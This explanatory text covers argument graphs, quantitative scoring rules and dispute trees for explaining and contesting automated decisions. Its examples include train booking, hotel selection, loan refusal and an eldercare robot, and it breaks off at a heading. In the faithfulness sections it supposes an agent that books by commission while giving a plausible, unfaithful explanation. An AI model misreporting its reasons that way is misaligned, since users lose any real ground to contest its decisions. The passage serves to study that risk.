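# Argument graphs for explaining and contesting the decisions of autonomous agents

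## Argument graphs, faithful explanations and the grounds for a challenge

An argument graph is a set of arguments with links that show which arguments attack or, in some versions, support others. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence, have used these graphs for about three decades to draw conclusions from conflicting reasons. They also use them to explain the choices of autonomous agents, which are software or robots that select actions without a person approving each one, and to give people who disagree with a choice something specific to object to.

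Suppose a software agent keeps a woman's calendar and has to decide whether to book her on the 7:10 train to a meeting in another city. Two reasons favour the booking: the train arrives an hour before the meeting, and the ticket costs half as much as one for the next train. Engineering works on the line may cause a delay, which counts against it. The agent books the train. If it gives the woman only the ticket, she can keep it or cancel it. If it also gives her the three reasons and a record of how they led to the booking, she can point out that her calendar has the wrong starting time for the meeting, which makes the first reason false. This helps her only if the agent really acted on those reasons and can use the correction.

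### Attack and defence

The simplest kind of graph has attacks and nothing else. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined it as a pair: a set of arguments, and a relation that lists which argument attacks which. He deliberately left out what the arguments contain. Only their position in the graph counts. Three arguments about the train are enough to show how it works:

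- *a*: Book the 7:10, because it arrives an hour before the meeting.
- *b*: Engineering works will delay the 7:10 until after the meeting has begun.
- *c*: The railway has called off the engineering works.

Here *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. A set of arguments defends one of its members if every argument that attacks the member is itself attacked by something in the set. A set is admissible if no argument in it attacks another and the set defends all its members. The set containing *a* and *c* is admissible because neither attacks the other, *c* attacks the only argument that attacks *a*, and nothing attacks *c*. Neither *a* nor *b* is admissible alone, because *a* does not attack *b* and *b* does not attack *c*. The booking therefore stands because *c* defends *a* against *b*. A dispute tree sets out such a defence as alternating moves by a proponent and an opponent.

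A challenge in this kind of graph is a new argument. Suppose the woman adds argument *d*, that the railway's notice concerns a different line. Now *d* attacks *c*, nothing attacks *d*, and no admissible set contains *a* any longer. She has not had to argue about the booking itself. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from medicine. A system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition the drug treats. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, and a solver recomputes the whole graph, which may reverse the recommendation. The example illustrates a proposal for how agents should work.

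Unlike the train example, Dung's own example has two arguments that attack each other. Two people from warring countries dispute who is blocking negotiations. The first says that the second's government does not recognise his, and the second replies that the first's government does not recognise his either. Each argument can defend itself, so each forms an admissible set, and the graph alone does not determine which to accept. Dung defined a cautious way of reading such a graph, which accepts neither argument, and a bolder one, which allows either. An agent's designer has to choose between them. The first speaker then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government. This attacks the second speaker's reply and goes unanswered, so the first speaker wins.

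He wins because he had the last word, which is the principle Dung set out to capture. The principle is also a limitation, because an unanswered argument wins however weak it is, so a weak argument defeats a strong one if no defence is on record.

### Reasons with numbers

For many practical choices, people want to say how much a reason counts. A quantitative argument graph, which the literature calls a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), allows this. It consists of arguments, attacks, supports, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's starting value, before its attackers and supporters are considered. A rule then computes the argument's final strength from its base score, attackers and supporters.

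Several such rules exist. A common one is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to repair an earlier rule. Under the earlier rule, an argument with very strong attackers and no supporter could have strength 0, and adding one very weak supporter could make its strength jump to a much higher value. DF-QuAD removes this jump. It has two steps.

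The first step merges all the supporters of an argument into one supporting force. Two supporters with strengths *v* and *w* merge into *v* + *w* − *v* × *w*. For *n* supporters with strengths *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the force is 1 − (1 − *v*₁) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ). With no supporters, the force is 0. The attackers merge into one attacking force in the same way.

The second step compares the two forces:

- If they are equal, strength = base score.
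- If support is greater, strength = base score + (1 − base score) × (support − attack).
- If attack is greater, strength = base score − base score × (attack − support).

The argument's strength moves from its base score up towards 1 or down towards 0, and the difference between the forces is the fraction of the remaining distance it covers. The calculation starts with arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose strength is their base score, and works towards the root, which is the argument in question. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) explains that one pass is enough if the graph has no loops. If the graph has loops, the strengths sometimes never settle on fixed values.

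The booking is the root, with a base score of 0.5, and the agent books if the root ends above 0.5. This calculation leaves out the cheap ticket for now. The early arrival supports the booking at 0.8 and the engineering works attack it at 0.6. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the root ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the agent books. The woman doubts the meeting time in her calendar and lowers the early arrival to 0.4. Attack now exceeds support by 0.2, so the root ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the agent doesn't book.

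Adding the cheap ticket back as a second supporter, at 0.5, changes what her objection can achieve:

| Early arrival | Cheap ticket | Supporting force | Attacking force | Root | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | left out | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | book |
| 0.4 | left out | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | do not book |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 | book |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | book |

With both supporters in place, the same correction no longer reverses the booking. She would have to lower the early arrival to 0.2 just to bring the root back to 0.5. A valid objection to one reason can leave the decision unchanged, but the graph lets her see why.

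Rago and colleagues describe a larger design problem of the same kind, about whether a building management system or the occupants should control the ventilation in a room. Two arguments support the management system: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simple settings. Three others attack the point about elderly occupants, saying that user controls are fairly simple, that those who struggle will probably have carers, and that the building is meant for young professionals. Control by the occupants has one supporting argument, that it gives greater satisfaction, and one attacking argument, that careless users can cause losses. Every argument starts at 0.5. The three attacks combine into a force of 0.875 and reduce the point about elderly occupants to about 0.06. The management system still ends at about 0.77, almost entirely because of the energy saving, while control by the occupants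 stays at 0.5. The old rule and DF-QuAD give the same figures. Deleting any single argument leaves the management system ahead, though only just if it is the one about careless users, so an occupant who wants the controls would need to win on at least two points.

Such predictions are possible because of a property that Yin and colleagues prove for DF-QuAD and several of its rivals. In a graph without loops, raising the base score of a direct supporter never lowers the strength of the argument it supports, and raising that of a direct attacker never increases the strength of the argument it attacks, provided the supporter or attacker affects that argument by only one path. They also give each link its own weight, so a person can separately dispute how far a reason is true, by changing its base score, and how far it is relevant, by changing the weight on its link. Their algorithm takes the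 strength somebody wants an argument to have and searches for weights that produce it. That seems reasonable for tuning film recommendations to a viewer's taste, but someone disputing a decision needs to start from a reason for changing the outcome, beyond wanting it changed.

The numbers are the weakest part of the approach. The graph can show that the early arrival scored 0.8, but not why it did not score 0.7. The decision can also depend on the rule used to combine the scores. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes both DF-QuAD and a rule called quadratic energy, which adds strengths where DF-QuAD multiplies. Suppose a root has a base score of 0.5, two supporters at 0.5 each and one attacker at 0.9. DF-QuAD combines the supporters into 0.75, which is less than the attacker's 0.9, so the root falls to 0.425. Quadratic energy counts the supporters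 as 1.0, which is more than 0.9, so the root rises to about 0.505. At a threshold of 0.5, the two rules lead to opposite decisions from the same reasons and scores, and nothing in the reasons favours one rule over the other.

### When an explanation is faithful

The graph helps the woman only if it reflects how the agent chose. An explanation is faithful if it gives a correct account of how the system reached its decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the railway pays the agent's maker a commission, and the agent books whichever train earns the most commission. "It arrives an hour before your meeting" would then be true and persuasive, but it would not be the reason the agent booked that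 train.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of unfaithful explanations with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since one that looked odd would prompt doubt.

Faithfulness is also separate from the quality of the decision. The train that pays the highest commission may also be the best train. An agent that misreads a date and books the wrong day can still explain itself faithfully by showing the misread date. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a method has to explain a model's mistakes just as well as its successes, so nobody should test faithfulness by comparing explanations with the reasons a sensible person would have given. Faithful explanations of mistakes are especially useful to someone who wants to contest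 a decision.

Explanations can help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation, and their results would improve, even though every explanation was false.

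Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be perfectly faithful for a complex model, and called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and rely on indirect tests whose conclusions vary across tasks and models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that anyone who applies such a test has to specify what it compares and justify that choice, partly by the explanation's purpose. Argument graphs avoid some of these problems, but only in certain cases.

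### Three relations between a graph and a decision

Where the graph came from determines which cases those are. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) surveys explanations built from argument graphs and sorts these explanations into three types.

An explanation is intrinsic if the system uses the argument graph to make its decision. One film recommender in the survey builds arguments for and against suggesting a film, then uses them both to decide and to explain the decision. For example, it did not recommend *Hulk* to a user named Ana because an undefeated argument attacked the argument for recommending it.

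An explanation is complete when a proof shows that the graph exactly matches a system that decides in some other way. The survey's examples include scheduling, where the task is to assign jobs to machines so that all the work finishes early. Each possible assignment becomes an argument, and the attacks encode the constraints. An inefficient schedule corresponds to a set of arguments in which one attacks another, and that attack identifies two jobs that should swap machines.

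An approximate explanation comes from a graph that only imitates the decision-maker, because the mapping between them is incomplete. Čyras and colleagues place most graphs drawn from neural networks in this category, along with graphs drawn from Bayesian networks, which model how uncertain facts depend on one another. They add that the boundaries between the three types are not sharp and that some systems are hybrids.

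This is roughly a ranking by faithfulness, but an intrinsic graph can still mislead if the user sees only part of it, or a fluent paraphrase that omits the decisive argument. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) make the related point in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that reasoning with explicit symbols and rules is hardly enough to make a modern system explainable.

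Even a complete explanation may not reflect how the system reasons. A proof that the graph and the system always agree on the answer does not by itself show that they reach it in the same way; two people can add up a column of figures from opposite ends and get the same total. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much work on faithfulness assumes, often without saying so, that two models which make the same predictions use the same reasoning. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a schedule can be improved, but someone who objects to the reasoning should ask exactly what the proof covers.

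### What it takes to contest a decision

A decision is contestable if a person can challenge it on stated grounds and have it revised when the challenge succeeds. The European Union's data protection law already gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a fairly complete account of what a machine would need for people to exercise such a right.

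On their account, the system under challenge has a model that turns inputs into decisions, an explanation method, and a redress method that changes a decision or the way of deciding after a successful challenge. The challenger, a person or another machine, needs a way to produce grounds. The two sides also need a way to interact, whether through conversation in ordinary language or a formal protocol. Most work on explainable AI supplies only a model and an explanation.

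Leofante and colleagues illustrate the account with a bank whose model consists of three rules. An applicant who has a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed. Continuously employed applicants get the loan, and all others do not. A woman with a job and a career break applies, so the model refuses her. She or somebody else might challenge three things.

The applicant can challenge the output by saying that the refusal is wrong, on the ground that her employer encouraged the break so that she could train. She can also challenge the reasoning in her case. If her break was parental leave, she can object to the step from parental leave to a lack of continuous employment. A bank manager or a regulator, with no particular applicant in mind, can challenge the whole model by objecting that its definition of continuous employment is biased against people who take breaks.

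She can challenge the output without an explanation, because she can see the refusal and dispute it whatever the reason for it. An explanation would strengthen her case, since without one she might not think to mention the training. The other two targets can't be challenged without an explanation, because nobody can object to a step of reasoning without knowing that the model took it, or to a definition without knowing that the model contains it. She and the regulator also need different kinds of explanation. She needs the steps that led to her refusal, since a report that "career breaks" counted against her would not show how they did so. The regulator needs an account of how the model treats everyone.

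Faithfulness has practical consequences here. If the bank's explanation is plausible but false, the applicant will gather evidence against a step that the model never took, and even if she wins, the bank will fix the wrong thing.

Challenges can also differ in how far their effects reach. Local contestation changes one decision, while global contestation changes the shared reasoning and so affects later decisions. The target of a challenge does not always determine its reach. In the bank example, the applicant objects to the reasoning in her own case, but Leofante and colleagues suggest redressing this with an exception to the employment rule for training and parental leave, which would benefit every later applicant in her position.

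Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly, as the provision of enough information for a person to demand that a decision be revoked. They treat objections to the model as a whole as a matter of justification, for which the developers and the institution bear the burden of proof. They also set aside recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. Their disagreement with Leofante and colleagues is smaller than it looks, since a manager or a regulator challenges the whole model in the bank example. But their point about the burden of proof is a good one, because a refused applicant should not have to audit a bank.

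Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more sceptical about what explanations can achieve. An explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chances. This looks absurd and suggests that the model is wrong about someone similar to her, but it does not show that the model is wrong about her. They argue that three kinds of evidence do give grounds for reversal: false information about the person, neglected information that would overrule the decision, and equally well-supported models that decide the case differently.

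Their criticism is aimed at methods that probe a learned model by varying its inputs. It applies with less force to a graph that makes the decision itself, because defeating a reason in the graph removes part of the decision's support. The evidence they ask for also fits easily into such a graph. False information is a ground for lowering a base score, and neglected information can be added as a new argument. The disagreement between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy over identical scores looks much like their case of equally good models with different verdicts. Their objection to an earlier system for contesting decisions by appeal to norms is harder to answer. That system needed a complete logical specification of the norms and an ordering of the arguments by strength, which they consider difficult to provide in practice, and anyone who builds an argument graph for a bank faces much the same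 work.

Leofante and colleagues call computational argumentation "ideally suited" to contestable AI. They are argumentation researchers themselves, and one of them, Francesca Toni of Imperial College London, also helped develop the DF-QuAD rule and write the 2021 survey. They concede that the evidence so far consists of solutions to separate parts of the problem, and that combining them will take considerable engineering. The claim has to be tested one system at a time, mostly by asking three questions. Did the system use the graph to make the decision, or did somebody fit the graph to the decision afterwards? What can a person challenge: the output, the reasoning in one case, or the whole model? What changes when a challenge succeeds, and for whom?

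## Choosing a hotel: a dispute tree as the explanation

Suppose a program has to find a client somewhere to stay in London. It has three options: the John Howard Hotel, a hall of residence at Imperial College, and the Ritz. The client wants a place that is both cheap and near. Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, use this small problem to work out how arguments can explain a choice. They start from a record of which option meets which goal:

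| | Cheap | Near |
|---|---|---|
| College hall | yes | yes |
| Hotel | no | yes |
| Ritz | no | no |

The right answer is obvious, so a reader can check every step of the explanation against the table.

### What makes an option good

Fan and Toni define a decision framework as a set of options *D*, a set of goals *G*, and a function γ that gives, for each option *d*, the set γ(*d*) of goals it meets. An option either meets a goal or misses it, so no place is fairly cheap. They then define three criteria, from the strictest to the most lenient:

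- An option is strongly dominant if it meets every goal, so that γ(*d*) = *G*.
- An option is dominant if it meets every goal that any option meets.
- An option is weakly dominant if no other option meets all the same goals and at least one more.

The hall passes all three tests and the other two places fail all three. The tests give different results only when no option meets every goal. Without the hall, nothing is cheap, so the hotel is dominant but not strongly dominant. In another version, Fan and Toni add cleanliness as a third goal, which all three places meet, and the hall is no longer near. The hotel is then near and clean, and the hall is cheap and clean. Neither is dominant, because each misses a goal that the other meets, but both are weakly dominant. The Ritz is only clean, so it is not even weakly dominant.

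All dominant options meet the same goals, so a program can pick any of them without giving up any of the client's goals. If no option is dominant, there are always at least two weakly dominant options that meet different goals, and the program needs another reason to choose between them.

That further reason can be a ranking of the client's goals. Fan and Toni let her rank sets of goals as well as single goals, since two minor goals together may matter more to her than one major goal. They call an option g-preferred if it is weakly dominant and meets a condition against every other weakly dominant alternative. For each ranked set of goals that the alternative meets and the option misses, the option must meet a set ranked at least as high that the alternative misses.

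In the example, the hotel is near and quiet, while the hall is near and cheap. The client ranks quiet lowest, then cheap, then near, and puts near and quiet together at the top. The hall is cheaper, but only the hotel has the top-ranked pair, so the hotel wins. If she had ranked only the single goals, the hall would have won, because cheap ranks above quiet. Her ranking also leaves out near and cheap together, which the hall offers. If she places that pair above near and quiet, the hall wins. A client surprised by the recommendation could therefore ask whether anyone compared the two pairs.

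These criteria correspond to established methods of choice. Strong dominance matches the conjunctive method, which accepts only candidates that pass every threshold. Weak dominance is Pareto efficiency. The g-preferred criterion generalises the lexicographic method, which compares options on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. An explanation that works for Fan and Toni's criteria therefore works for these methods too.

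### Turning the table into arguments

To get arguments from the table, Fan and Toni use assumption-based argumentation, which gives arguments the internal structure that Dung's graphs leave out. *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* (Toni, 2014) describes three ingredients: rules, assumptions, and a contrary for each assumption. An argument uses rules to derive a conclusion from assumptions. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption the other rests on. Attacks can target only assumptions, so an argument that rests on none cannot be attacked.

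For strong dominance, the translation works as follows:

- Each "yes" in the table becomes a rule without conditions, which is simply a fact, such as "the hall is cheap".
- For every option and every goal there is an assumption that the option misses the goal. Its contrary is that the option meets it.
- For every option there is an assumption that the option is strongly dominant. Its contrary is that it is not.
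- For every option and every goal there is a rule that if the option misses the goal, it is not strongly dominant.

The London problem has three facts, nine assumptions and six further rules. Anyone may assume that a place misses a goal, and only a fact from the table defeats that assumption. Toni remarks that argumentation is overkill for a problem that needs no assumptions. The table contains only facts, so Fan and Toni have to add the assumptions themselves to give the two sides something to dispute.

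### The hall wins and the hotel loses

This is the dispute tree for the hall, in which the proponent and the opponent are roles and not real people:

| Node | Role | Conclusion | Assumption it rests on | Node it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proponent | The hall is strongly dominant | The hall is strongly dominant | none |
| 2 | Opponent | The hall is not strongly dominant | The hall is not cheap | 1 |
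| 3 | Proponent | The hall is cheap | none | 2 |
| 4 | Opponent | The hall is not strongly dominant | The hall is not near | 1 |
| 5 | Proponent | The hall is near | none | 4 |

At node 1, the proponent assumes the claim it wants to establish, and the rest of the tree shows whether that assumption can be defended. The opponent has one objection for each goal. The proponent answers each objection with a fact. Facts rest on no assumptions, so the opponent has no reply.

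The tree for the hotel starts in the same way. The opponent objects that the hotel is not near, and the proponent answers that it is. The opponent then objects that the hotel is not cheap. No fact in the table defeats this objection, so the proponent cannot answer it, and the hotel is not strongly dominant.

*Dialectic proof procedures for assumption-based, admissible argumentation* (Dung, Kowalski and Toni, 2005) gives the general rules for a dispute tree. The root holds the proponent's opening argument. Every argument that attacks one of the proponent's arguments appears directly below it. Each of the opponent's arguments has exactly one reply below it, which attacks one of its assumptions, called the culprit. The tree contains no other arguments. The assumptions in all the proponent's arguments form the defence set. The tree is admissible if no culprit is in that set, meaning that the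 proponent never attacks an assumption its own defence relies on.

Dung and colleagues prove that the defence set of an admissible tree is admissible in the same sense as a set of arguments. They also prove the converse, that an argument has an admissible tree if its assumptions belong to some admissible set. For the hall, the defence set contains only the assumption that the hall is strongly dominant. The culprits are the assumptions that it is not cheap and that it is not near. Neither is in the defence set, so the tree is admissible.

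If every branch of a tree ends, as in the London example, the tree is automatically admissible. A tree with endless branches needs a separate check. When two arguments attack each other, as in Dung's 1995 example of two people from warring countries, the proponent and the opponent can repeat themselves forever, but the tree is still admissible because neither uses the other's argument. *Web-based Argumentation* (2016) gives an example with three arguments that attack one another in a circle. There the proponent has to reuse the opponent's first argument, which attacks the proponent's opening argument, so the defence attacks itself and fails.

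The hotel's tree breaks the rules because one of the opponent's arguments has no reply. Fan and Toni relax the rule because clients also want to know why a place wasn't chosen. For a losing option, they require a tree that leaves as few objections unanswered as possible. Otherwise the tree could also omit the available reply to "not near", which would make the hotel look worse than it is.

### What the tree adds to a list of goals

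Fan and Toni also define a much shorter explanation, which they call lean. The hall's lean explanation is that it meets both goals, being cheap and being near, and the hotel's is that it misses only one, being cheap. They prove that you can read the lean explanation off the dispute tree. For the hall, it consists of the facts at the ends of the branches, and for the hotel, it is the goal in the unanswered objection.

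Lean explanations are meant for people who do not need to know how the choice was made, and trees for people who do. In the example so far, the tree adds very little, because one sentence conveys everything in its five nodes: "We recommend places that meet all your goals, and the hall meets both."

The difference is clearer when the criterion is less strict. In the version without the hall, the hotel is dominant. The lean explanation lists the goal it meets (near) and the goal it misses (cheap), but a client may well wonder why missing a goal did not matter. In the tree, the opponent objects that the hotel is not cheap, and the proponent replies that no other place is cheap either. The trees show why the same missed goal rules the hotel out under strong dominance but not under dominance.

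A failed defence can also be informative. If the proponent argues for the Ritz in this version, the best available answer to "the Ritz is not near" is that nowhere else is near either. The opponent then points out that the hotel is near, so the client learns which rival beat the Ritz and on which goal. The lean explanation here also includes the hotel and nearness, but leaves out the failed defence.

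A client can dispute a fact about the hall with only a lean explanation, but disputing the reasoning requires the tree, or at least a statement of the criterion. It is plausible but unproven that a tree helps an ordinary client. Fan and Toni did not test either kind of explanation on users, and they wrote the dialogue versions of their trees by hand, leaving automatic generation to later work.

The tree also hides some of the reasoning. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) criticises abstract dispute trees for ignoring the internal structure of arguments, which makes the inferences hard to follow. Fan and Toni accept a version of this point, since the tree uses a single node even when it takes several steps to establish that an option meets a goal. Fan and Toni suggest that a program could reveal those steps on request.

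### What the theorems guarantee

Four theorems, one for each criterion, link the table to the trees. The first states that an option is strongly dominant exactly when the argument for its strong dominance is admissible in the translated framework. The only attacks on that argument are objections, one for each goal, that the option misses the goal. Only the fact that the option meets the goal can defeat such an objection, and the framework contains this fact exactly when the table has a "yes" for that option and goal. Every objection can therefore be defeated if and only if the option meets every goal.

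The theorems for dominance and weak dominance work in a similar way. (The printed theorem on weak dominance has "dominant" where it should have "weakly dominant", but the proof concerns the right criterion.)

The fourth theorem, on g-preferred options, has a gap. A g-preferred option has to be weakly dominant, but the translation does not test for this. Suppose the client wants somewhere near, cheap and quiet, and has ranked near above cheap but has not ranked quiet. Two guesthouses are near and neither is cheap, but only the second is quiet. The second meets every goal the first meets and one more, so the first is not weakly dominant and cannot be g-preferred. Yet every objection in the translated framework concerns near or cheap, on which the two are equal, so the argument for the first guesthouse is admissible. A program that relied on this theorem could therefore produce a valid tree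 for an option that is not g-preferred. Requiring the option to pass the test for weak dominance as well would close the gap.

The trees are complete explanations where the theorems hold, and Fan and Toni classify their work as providing complete explanations. They add that the argument frameworks could also be used to make the decision directly, which would make the explanation intrinsic.

This guarantee covers only the criterion and the table, not the program that made the booking. Like the train-booking agent, that program might choose by commission. If the hall paid the highest commission, the program could still print the five-node tree, and every node would be correct. A client who receives a valid tree with each recommendation still has some protection, because the program cannot produce one for a place that fails the criterion. If the hotel paid the highest commission, for example,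 no admissible tree would show that it was strongly dominant. But the commission could still decide among places that pass the criterion, and the client would have no way to tell.

The theorems also don't guarantee that the table is accurate. If somebody entered the hall's price wrongly, the tree will contain the same mistake.

### The client shows that the hall is not cheap

Suppose the client rings the college and learns that the hall costs far more than the program's data indicated. The tree shows her that the claim to challenge is node 3, where the hall's being cheap is recorded as a fact. She cannot attack node 3 with another argument because it rests on no assumptions. Somebody has to correct the table, and a program that is open to challenge must give her a way to get this done.

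With the correction made, the hall and the hotel each meet one goal, near, and the Ritz meets none:

| Criterion | Good options before | Good options after |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly dominant | hall | none |
| Dominant | hall | hall and hotel |
| Weakly dominant | hall | hall and hotel |

Her gain depends on the program's criterion. Under strong dominance, the objection that the hall is not cheap now goes unanswered, as it did for the hotel, so the program has nothing left to recommend. Under dominance, the hall is still a good choice because no other place is cheap either, but the hotel is now just as good. If she wanted the hotel, removing the only objection to it is not enough, because nothing in the criterion favors it over the hall and the program could keep recommending the hall.

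If the program uses one table for everybody, the correction also helps the next client, who will see that the hall is not cheap. If each client has her own table, because clients differ on what counts as cheap, the correction changes only one client's table.

Fan and Toni also describe a richer model that allows challenges inside the tree. It replaces the table with a decision graph, whose arrows lead from an option through its attributes to the goals, which are now convenience and cheapness. The hall costs £50 a night, which is cheap, and it is in South Kensington, which is near and therefore convenient. The Ritz costs £200 but has a promotional discount, and the price and discount together count as cheap.

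Some of the arrows hold only by default. The arrow from the hall to £50 fails during term time. In the tree, the proponent now argues that the hall is cheap because it costs £50, assuming that the default holds. The opponent attacks this assumption by pointing out that it is term time. The proponent has no answer, so the hall is no longer strongly dominant. It is convenient but not cheap, while the Ritz is cheap but not convenient, and both are weakly dominant. If the client ranks cheapness above convenience, the Ritz is the g-preferred choice.

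A client who hears that the Ritz is the cheap option will probably want to dispute the rule that makes a discounted £200 cheap. That rule is not a default, so the tree contains no assumption for her to attack. She would also have to go outside the tree to show that term has ended, because the conditions that cancel a default are fixed. Fan and Toni mention allowing arguments against such conditions as a possible extension. Whoever builds the graph therefore decides in advance which claims a client can challenge by argument.

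### Several valid trees for one choice

Under dominance, the proponent can answer the objection that the hall is not cheap by replying either that it is cheap or that no other place is. Both replies are correct given the original table, so there are two admissible trees for the same recommendation.

Fan and Toni prefer the tree whose final nodes rest on fewer assumptions. "The hall is cheap" is a fact and rests on none, whereas "no other place is cheap" is an undefeated assumption. The client therefore sees the tree containing "the hall is cheap". If she refutes that claim, the hall remains dominant because no other place is cheap, a reason she was never shown. The first explanation was correct, but it didn't show that the recommendation could hold even if the hall were not cheap.

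This is because a dispute tree includes every attack by the opponent but only one successful reply to each, as Dung and colleagues explain. One reply per attack is enough to prove that an option is good, but someone who wants to overturn the recommendation would be better served by a list of all the successful replies. The client would then know that she has to show both that the hall is not cheap and that some other place is. If she found a discount at the hotel, for example, the hotel would meet both goals and be the only strongly dominant option.

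Listing every reply would make the explanation longer, and trees can already grow large. A winning tree for strong dominance has only one objection and one reply per goal, so ten goals give 21 nodes however many places are on the list. Weak dominance requires a comparison with each rival on each goal that the rival meets, so ten places and five goals can produce 45 objections and a tree of 91 nodes.

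The tree grows even larger when the client ranks sets of goals. The example with the quiet hotel has only two places and four ranked sets, yet the opponent already has five objections to the opening argument. If a client ranked every possible combination of five goals, a place with nine rivals could face 720 such objections. Nobody would read all of that tree, so a program would have to pick out the branches that matter to the client. That summary could again omit the reason she would have challenged.

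Trees can also be slow to compute. The trees for the three simple criteria never go more than three moves below the root, but assumption-based argumentation also covers much harder problems. Dung and colleagues cite a result that deciding whether a set of assumptions is admissible is NP-complete for logic programs, so no known method is fast in every case. *Web-based Argumentation* describes a solver that draws dispute trees in a web browser. It ran faster on average than an established solver but failed with errors on more cases, and its usability is untested.

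### Rejecting the criterion itself

A person may accept every fact in the tree and still think the decision is wrong. In one of Fan and Toni's examples, adapted from a textbook, a graduate school requires foreign applicants to have at least 550 on TOEFL (a test of English), 1200 on the GRE (a general admissions test), and a grade average of 3.0. One applicant has 582 on TOEFL and 1420 on the GRE, the highest of the five candidates, but her grade average is 2.8. The school rejects her and admits another applicant whose GRE score is 1210.

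Her dispute tree would show an unanswered objection that her grades are too low. She might want to reply that her GRE score makes up for them, but the framework cannot represent this reply. It records only that she passed the GRE threshold, just as the applicant with 1210 did, and it does not let strength on one goal offset weakness on another. A quantitative argument graph would allow such a trade-off, but someone would have to justify its numbers. Her complaint is about the school's choice of criterion, so whoever made that choice should answer it.

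The hotel client could have a similar complaint, for example if her employer is paying and she no longer cares about the price. The simplest remedy is to remove cheapness from her goals, which makes the hall and the hotel both strongly dominant, even on the original table. The tree helps her see that she should ask for this change, but she can't make the point as an argument, because the criterion consists of rules and in assumption-based argumentation only assumptions can be attacked.

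A designer could change this with a device that Dung and colleagues describe for a different purpose. They make a rule's conclusion open to attack by adding an assumption to its conditions. The rule that disqualifies the hotel could become "if the hotel is not cheap, and cheapness is required, then the hotel is not strongly dominant". "Cheapness is required" would be an assumption, with "cheapness is not required" as its contrary. The client could then argue for the contrary on the grounds that her employer is paying. This would answer the objection that disqualified the hotel and make the hotel as good a choice as the hall.

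The rewritten rule would express a different criterion, under which a good option has to meet only the goals that are still required after the dispute. Fan and Toni's first theorem does not cover this criterion, so the designer would need a new proof before promising that the trees match the decisions. Someone would also have to decide which reasons count against a requirement. A hotel client could probably decide that for herself, but a graduate school would be unlikely to let applicants decide which scores to ignore.

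## A care robot that explains its actions by its duties

In the hotel example, the programmer also chose the criterion. A robot that looks after elderly people needs a more contentious one, because it has to decide when a patient's health matters more than his wish to be left alone. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes such a robot, built both in simulation and as a physical machine. It chose actions by an ethical ranking but could not explain them. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) uses an argument graph to explain the actions of this robot, whose criterion comes from ethicists.

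The robot can take six actions: charge its battery, remind a patient to take medication and fetch it, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn a patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a waiting position and seek a task. Ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication", describe its situation. It has seven duties: to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm to the patient, do the patient good, maintain contact, respect autonomy and prevent long immobility. Each action has a whole-number score for each duty, from −2 (strongly violates it) to 2 (strongly satisfies it).

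### Where the ranking comes from

Anderson and Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, wrote a program called GenEth that learns a ranking of actions from ethicists' judgements. For each pair of actions, the ethicists agree on how far each one satisfies or violates each duty, and say which is better. GenEth turns these cases into clauses, each of which sets a lower bound for every duty. The bound is the least by which one action must exceed another on that duty or, if the bound is negative, the most by which it may fall short. GenEth starts with every bound as low as possible and raises some of them until no clause favours an action that the ethicists judged worse. The care robot's ranking has ten clauses, and one action outranks another if it meets all the bounds in at least one clause.

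The ranking therefore agrees with every case GenEth learned from, but that doesn't guarantee good judgement in new ones. In a test of GenEth's principles in four domains, five ethicists answered 28 questions each and agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, about 88%. That is encouraging, but 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's ethicist.

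Anderson and colleagues expect ethicists to reach a consensus in this area because people agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. This seems plausible for battery charging but less obvious for how soon a robot should report a man who refuses his pills.

### Why the robot warns and does not charge

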